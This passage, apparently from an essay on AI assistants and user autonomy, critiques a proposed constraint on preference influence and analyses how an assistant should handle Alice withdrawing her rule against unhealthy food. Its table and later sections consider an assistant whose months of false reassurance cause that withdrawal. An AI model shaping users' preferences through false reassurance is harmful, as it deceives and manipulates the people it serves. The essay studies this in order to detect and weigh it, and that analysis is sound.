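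The formulas do not quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change, but Δ(*t*) is the whole gap at time *t*, so preferences could jump to the limit in a single step. To limit speed, the constraint would have to restrict how much the gap changes between steps. A lasting change also counts against the budget again at every step, so even a small permanent effect will eventually exceed it. And because the formula compares expected preferences, it would register no influence from a system that was equally likely to push someone 20 points towards fast food or 20 points away from it. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this, because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences of states.

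These limits are most restrictive in education and therapy, where lasting change is usually the purpose. For example, a person with a fear of flying might turn down 80% of trips without treatment, 50% after seeing a human therapist and 30% after using an AI therapist. The AI's effect is a 50-point divergence if the baseline is no treatment, which the constraint may forbid, but only 20 points if the baseline is the human therapist. Kanwal and Tran suggest the second kind of baseline for education, using a human tutor. But the constraint measures only the size of a divergence, so a tutor that inspired pupils more than a human tutor would count against the limit just as one that discouraged them would.

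Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for people whose existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They don't specify the baseline, the distance measure or either limit, or say who should choose them, and they report no experiments. If a company used last year's version of its own product as the baseline, each version could stay within the limits while the influence accumulated from year to year. A regulator, a professional body or the user might choose differently. On the role-based view, these choices could follow what a good tutor or therapist would do, but the limits would then depend on prior agreement about good teaching and therapy.

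### The withdrawn food request

Alice told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, and now she wants fast food. Respect for autonomy alone does not determine which preference the assistant should follow, because her first request was also an exercise of autonomy, meant to bind her later. The answer depends largely on why she changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues leave the case open, so the verdicts in this table only illustrate how each criterion might apply.

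| Reason for the withdrawal | Present preference | Endorsement | Process | Role norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her doctor says she has recovered | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A craving she will regret tomorrow | Accept | Reject | Unclear | Remind her why she made the rule |
| Months of false reassurance from the assistant | Accept | Accept if she stays content | Reject | Correct the reassurance, then ask again |
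| She has slowly stopped caring about her health | Accept | Accept | Unclear | Accept |

All four criteria agree only when Alice has a good reason that did not come from the assistant. They differ most over false reassurance, because her contentment is sincere but the assistant caused it. The last row is unclear under the process criterion because nobody deceived or pressured Alice, but she did not direct the change either.

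If the assistant compromised when Alice had a craving, by placing tonight's order and keeping the rule for tomorrow, it would defeat the rule's purpose, because she made the rule for evenings like this one. A waiting period she had agreed to in advance would work better.

The assistant also has to track who withdrew the rule and whether the withdrawal still stands. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models on commitments made in group chats. Smaller models often acknowledged that the person entitled to cancel a commitment had done so, but then lost track of the cancellation. Letting them reason first reduced this error from 67% to 33% for one model and from 53% to 9% for another. Larger models kept track of the conversation but tended to let whoever was speaking cancel the commitment. Alice's assistant should therefore record who made the rule, whether it is in force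 and who last changed it.

### The data each criterion needs

A learner that follows present preferences needs the least data. It must know when a request was made, who made it, and whether it applies only to tonight or from now on. The other criteria require evidence that an order for fast food does not contain.

**Stated reasons.** The assistant could ask Alice why she changed her mind. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model guides users through a dialogue about their values and builds a reward model from what they say. It cites consumer research in which prompting people to consider trade-offs produced more stable preferences. A reason such as "my doctor says I've recovered" helps the assistant judge both whether Alice endorses the change and what process produced it, though a hungry user may give any reason that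 will get the assistant to place the order.

**Delayed confirmation.** Asking the user again a day or a week later helps separate a craving from a lasting change. Ideally, the assistant asks before it deletes the rule, because people tend to favour what they have already chosen. Confirmation cannot show whether the assistant caused the change.

The process criterion therefore needs an exposure history, meaning a record of what the assistant told Alice about food and health, and when. The record could show that reassurance came before the withdrawal. To find out whether reassurance makes withdrawals more common, a company would have to vary it at random among users.

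Independent raters could read the conversation and judge it against rules like those in *Who's in Charge?*, or against published norms for assistants. These raters have no stake in the order, but they bring their own views about health and freedom, and their judgments, like any rater's, can drift.

### From data to the weight of an update

A developer could use such data to set the weight of each update, much as non-stationary DPO uses the age of a comparison. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, which nobody has tested. Suppose that 30% of withdrawals reflect a lasting change, and that a week later users confirm 90% of the lasting ones and 20% of the others. If Alice confirms hers, the probability that it is lasting is

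$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.66$$

If she does not confirm it, the probability falls to about 0.05.

Suppose the company also randomly assigned users to two versions of the assistant. With Alice's version, 12% of users withdraw a rule like hers, compared with 9% for a version that never offers reassurance. If reassurance never prevents a withdrawal, three quarters of the withdrawals under Alice's version would have happened without it. If the withdrawals that reassurance causes are also as likely to last as the others, the probability that Alice's withdrawal will last and would have happened without reassurance is 0.66 × 0.75, or about 0.49.

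The same data support three different weights. Someone who follows present preferences would give the withdrawal a weight of 1, someone who requires endorsement might give it 0.66, and someone who also objects to the assistant's influence might give it 0.49. If the assistant deletes the rule whenever the weight exceeds 0.5, the first two would have it delete the rule and the third would have it keep the rule. More data would make the estimates more precise, but whether to discount a sincere preference because of its origin is a value judgment. The choice of threshold is also a value judgment, because it depends on whether it is worse to refuse someone who has changed her mind or to indulge someone who has not.

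The developer could ask Alice, when she makes the rule, what should count as withdrawing it. She might require a day's delay or a conversation with her doctor. This would probably respect her autonomy more than a default chosen by the company, although it would let her earlier self set the terms for her later self.
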